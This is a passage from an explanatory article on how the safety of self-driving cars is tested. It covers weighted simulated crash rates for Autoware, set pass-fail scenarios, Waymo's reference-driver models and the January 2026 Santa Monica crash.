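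A car this unsafe is also an easy case for the method. Crashes that the surrogate model doesn't predict occur in testing only as often as in natural traffic. For Autoware, that is probably often enough for a short test to include them, but a short test of a car that crashes once per million miles could miss them. The Autoware result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for a car that is ready for the public.

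Liu and colleagues may also have biased the estimate by excluding laps in which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. If the car got stuck in 10 percent of laps in adversarial traffic and hardly ever in natural traffic, dividing the weighted crashes by the remaining 90 percent of laps would make the estimate about 11 percent too high. The exclusion also omits a danger, because a car stopped in a roundabout can cause a crash.

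The earlier track tests give a rough idea of how much crash estimates depend on things other than sampling. In 2023 Feng and colleagues tested Autoware on a Lincoln MKZ at the same facility, and their figures imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. Even if each test covered only a tenth of a mile, that is 14 crashes per million miles, about 200 times fewer than in the 2025 estimate. The software versions and routes differed, and the 2023 traffic followed a simpler model, so both figures could be right. But the difference is far too large for sampling error to explain.

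### The faults it found

The laps were more useful for finding faults, which doesn't require weights. Liu and colleagues describe three:

- At a small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path to avoid a vehicle edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed scenario could easily have missed it. The Autoware developers fixed the error after Liu and colleagues reported it.
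- When the car had the right of way, it didn't slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. This caused several crashes at roundabouts.
- While turning left on a green light, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection because it expected a vehicle on the cross street to drive through a red light. Its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account, a limitation that the Autoware manual already mentions.

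Only the second of these directly causes collisions. The first may not have affected the estimated crash rate, because Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the car got stuck.

The set scenarios exposed simpler weaknesses. In one, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead of the car, away from a crosswalk. At 5 metres per second, the car's usual speed in this scenario, steady braking at less than 0.9 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The car braked only when it was very close, at no more than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. In another, a vehicle turned left across the car's path. The car needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid it but reached only 3 m/s².

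### Small tests on the track

Liu and colleagues also ran a few tests with real cars at Mcity, mainly to show that the procedure works outside a simulator. They tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 in two of the scenarios, one with a vehicle turning left across its path and one with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. The dummy car and dummy child rode on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. The testers attached a positioning device to the Tesla but sent the car no information, so it relied on its own sensors.

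The Tesla passed all ten cases, five per scenario. If the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in four.

For the crash-rate test, Liu and colleagues reused the 2023 set-up, with Autoware driving the Lincoln in virtual traffic. The car crashed in several ways over multiple laps. In the one crash they describe, a virtual vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. They say the crashes were consistent with the simulation but give no crash rate for the track. Running enough laps to compare a weighted crash rate from the track with the simulated rate would have tested how well the simulator represents the car's steering and braking.

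### What changed in October 2026

A two-part paper in October 2026 revised the assessment. Liu and colleagues renamed the part with set scenarios the Behavioral Competency Test and added a way to state how confident a tester can be after a pass. The crash-rate part is still called the Driving Intelligence Test.

The method for the set scenarios assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. A pass in a riskier case covers a narrower range of distances and speeds, so the tester places hard cases closer together and adds cases until the confidence reaches a target such as 95 percent. The method leaves out trivial cases and those in which no car could avoid a collision.

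In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues assume there is no chance of a hidden failure near a passed case. If that assumption is wrong, the 95 percent figure is too. Without it, a tester who drew 36 cut-in cases at random and saw no collisions could conclude only, by the zero-event rule, that the car fails in fewer than about 8 percent of such cases.

In the second part, Liu and colleagues report that Autoware again passed 6 of 14 scenarios, though not the same six. The table shows the four scenarios whose result changed and three others. In 2025 the researchers counted cases with at least one collision in three runs, while the 2026 figures come from single runs.

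| Scenario | 2025: cases with a collision | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Vehicle in the next lane drifts over | 7 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Car makes an unprotected left turn | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 |
| Vehicle turns right in front of the car | 39 of 72 | 6 of 216 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts over | 51 of 51 | 109 of 153 |
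| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 78 of 99 |

A different choice of cases could explain some of these changes, but the right-turn and roundabout-merge scenarios had the same number of cases both times, so the software or the test set-up has probably changed. The crash rate is still 3.01 per thousand miles, from the same 3,500 laps and 936 hours, so the October figure is evidently the 2025 result repeated, not independent confirmation of it. The crash rate and the scenario results in the new paper may therefore describe different versions of the car.

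In the October results, Liu and colleagues also graded how cautiously the car drove in each run, because a car can pass with a poor margin. Autoware passed the scenario in which a vehicle drifts over from the next lane, but in 51 percent of runs they graded its driving before the other vehicle had moved across as aggressive. It was overcautious in 81 percent of cut-ins, and it usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left a crosswalk. Overcautious driving can also be dangerous, since a driver behind may not expect the car to brake.

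### Checking a prediction against the road

The Autoware estimate applies to traffic on a closed track, so nobody can compare it with a public road record. The strongest evidence for this kind of testing would come from comparing a predicted crash rate with the rate after deployment. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to publish the prediction before the cars start driving, along with the software version, roads, hours and weather it covers, and couldn't use the fleet's own crashes to adjust the simulator.

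The tester has to state which crashes the prediction counts. The IIHS study that TechSpot reported found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, while Waymo's own rate for crashes with a reported injury is 0.67. A prediction of one crash per million miles would be 22 percent below the first figure and 49 percent above the second. A simulator can register every light contact, so the tester needs a rule for which simulated collisions would appear in the road data.

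Sampling error limits how small a difference between the predicted and observed crash rates can be detected. Suppose the prediction has a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 30 percent, and the fleet then has 30 crashes, which gives the observed rate about the same precision. The two rates would have to differ by a factor of about 1.7 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

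At its injury-crash rate, Waymo would have 30 such crashes in about 45 million miles, which it now drives in about three months. Thirty crashes with serious injuries or deaths would take about 15 years. A developer could therefore realistically check a simulator's predictions only for less severe crashes, and would then have to argue that the simulator predicts the rarer, worse ones equally well.

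Even a series of successful predictions would be a biased sample. If a simulator predicts a high crash rate, the developer will fix the software before releasing it, as the Autoware team did with the roundabout error. Only predictions low enough for the developer to release the software can then be checked against the public record. Test tracks can partly fill this gap because cars that aren't ready for the road can be driven there.

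*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a track at Tongji University in Shanghai that combines 14 automated cars with virtual vehicles, and compares the results with real-world experiments. When a type of test looks less credible, the system replaces some of the virtual elements with physical ones. This checks the realism of individual encounters but not a crash rate, because the platform makes its adversarial vehicles more aggressive whenever the tested car copes well.

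### Comparing the car with a careful driver

Waymo also uses simulation in a way that doesn't require a crash rate. It puts its software and a computer model of a careful human driver, known as a *reference driver*, into the same dangerous situation and compares the results. Its earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict and predicts when that driver would react. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD, which also predicts whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both.

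Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the underlying model works. At each time step, the simulated driver goes through four stages:

1. The driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it appears to grow. If it appears to grow too slowly, the driver doesn't notice.
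2. The driver imagines many possible paths for that vehicle, favouring those that follow the rules of the road. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver stops assuming that it will go back to following them.
3. The driver compares the likely outcome of the current plan with the preferred one, such as staying in lane without a collision. The mismatch counts as surprise, which accumulates over time.
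4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver chooses a new plan. The model limits how many plans the driver can consider and allows 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations: a vehicle ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, in which another vehicle pulled out from the right at an intersection. The model closely reproduced what people did in driving simulators, including when they reacted and which manoeuvre they chose.

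This is much better evidence than a fit to the original data, but the model has separate rules of the road for each situation, and the other vehicle never responds to the driver. None of the three situations involves a pedestrian. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, but the company has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can check the model.

### The Santa Monica crash

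A crash in January 2026 shows that such a comparison can be incomplete. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that a child stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California, and that a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the crash happened during morning drop-off and that the child walked to the pavement afterwards. It also reports Waymo's model estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

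The car's advantage in this comparison comes from reacting sooner. The comparison assumes that both drivers approach at the same speed, and if both also brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph corresponds to about 0.3 seconds of reaction time.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated-vehicle safety, objects to that assumption in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off and avoided a panic stop, or would have taken another route. He also points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records.

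Arithmetic supports his point. For a given braking force and distance, braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo car's braking reduced it from 17² to 6², a difference of 253, so the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had started braking at the same place from just under 16 mph (the square root of 253). The modelled human's braking reduced the square of the speed by only 93, which is enough to stop in time from about 9.6 mph. A person with ordinary reactions driving at 9 mph would therefore have avoided the collision that the car had at 17 mph.

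Waymo says that ReD can also represent this kind of anticipation. If so, a later comparison could model how fast the reference driver would approach the school. The result would depend on what people expect of a careful driver near a school, which is harder to measure than reaction time. Axios reports that NHTSA, which is investigating the crash, plans to examine whether the car drove cautiously enough for a school zone. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, because what the child did before coming into view matters too.

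A weighted test could also include a reference driver. The tester would run the car and the human driver model through the same scenarios with the same importance weights, then report the ratio of their crash rates. If every hazard were twice as common in the simulator as on real roads, both rates would double and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would still be wrong if the simulator got the mix of hazards wrong, as in the earlier example with two causes of crashes.

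### Safety cases and standards

Companies usually present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Liu and colleagues' October review lists the main standards that apply. UL 4600 gives methods for assessing a safety case as a whole, and ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover hazards from faulty hardware and software, and from functions that aren't good enough for their purpose.

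Liu and colleagues object that these standards examine the vehicle's functions and judge it on scenarios fixed in advance. If that description is right, a company could apply the standards without estimating a crash rate.

Waymo's published approach to its safety case covers hazards from the system's architecture, hazards from its behaviour and hazards that arise in service. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, uses the same ideas as the ISO standards in its work on behaviour. Liu and colleagues say the details of the companies' test procedures are mostly unavailable to the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies calculate a simulated crash rate, or how much it contributes to the decision to release a new version.

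Liu and colleagues also say that no systematic programme of independent testing exists for automated vehicles, and they propose their own assessment as a model for one. For now, most of the people known to rely on weighted crash rates are the researchers who develop them. The Autoware developers acted on a fault that the test found, but they could have done so without knowing the crash rate.

### Pass-fail tests or crash rates?

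Set scenarios are easier to use in regulation. A tester can repeat them on a physical track with the car's own sensors, without having to know how often each situation occurs in traffic. A failure also gives engineers a specific problem to solve, such as braking too late for a pedestrian. And the public can reasonably expect some things of any car whatever its average record, much as a person who can't stop for a red light should fail a driving test.

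But a list of scenarios can be incomplete, and a company that knows the list can tune its software to pass. The 14 scenarios cover types of collision that made up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021, but one scenario can't represent every crash of its type. The other vehicles also follow a fixed script. Such a test can't measure whether a car stays out of another driver's blind spot, because the scenario begins after the danger has arisen.

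A pass-fail result also doesn't distinguish rare failures from common ones. In the October tests, Autoware failed both the pedestrian scenario and the unprotected left turn, but it hit the pedestrian away from the crosswalk in 79 percent of runs and another vehicle during the left turn in only 2.6 percent. If dangerous left turns like those in the test happened about 30 times as often as the pedestrian encounters, the two weaknesses would cause about the same number of collisions. A developer deciding which to fix first would need to know how often each situation occurs and how badly people would be hurt in each kind of crash.

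A crash rate covers both kinds of failure and reflects how the car drives before a dangerous moment. It also allows a direct comparison with human drivers, which set scenarios don't. However, a good average can hide an unacceptable weakness, and the rate is only as reliable as the simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues therefore use both tests. A car would have to pass every scenario first, and the crash-rate test would then check for dangers that the scenarios left out. Autoware failed at the first stage, which leaves open the harder question of whether a weighted estimate can be trusted for a car that passes.
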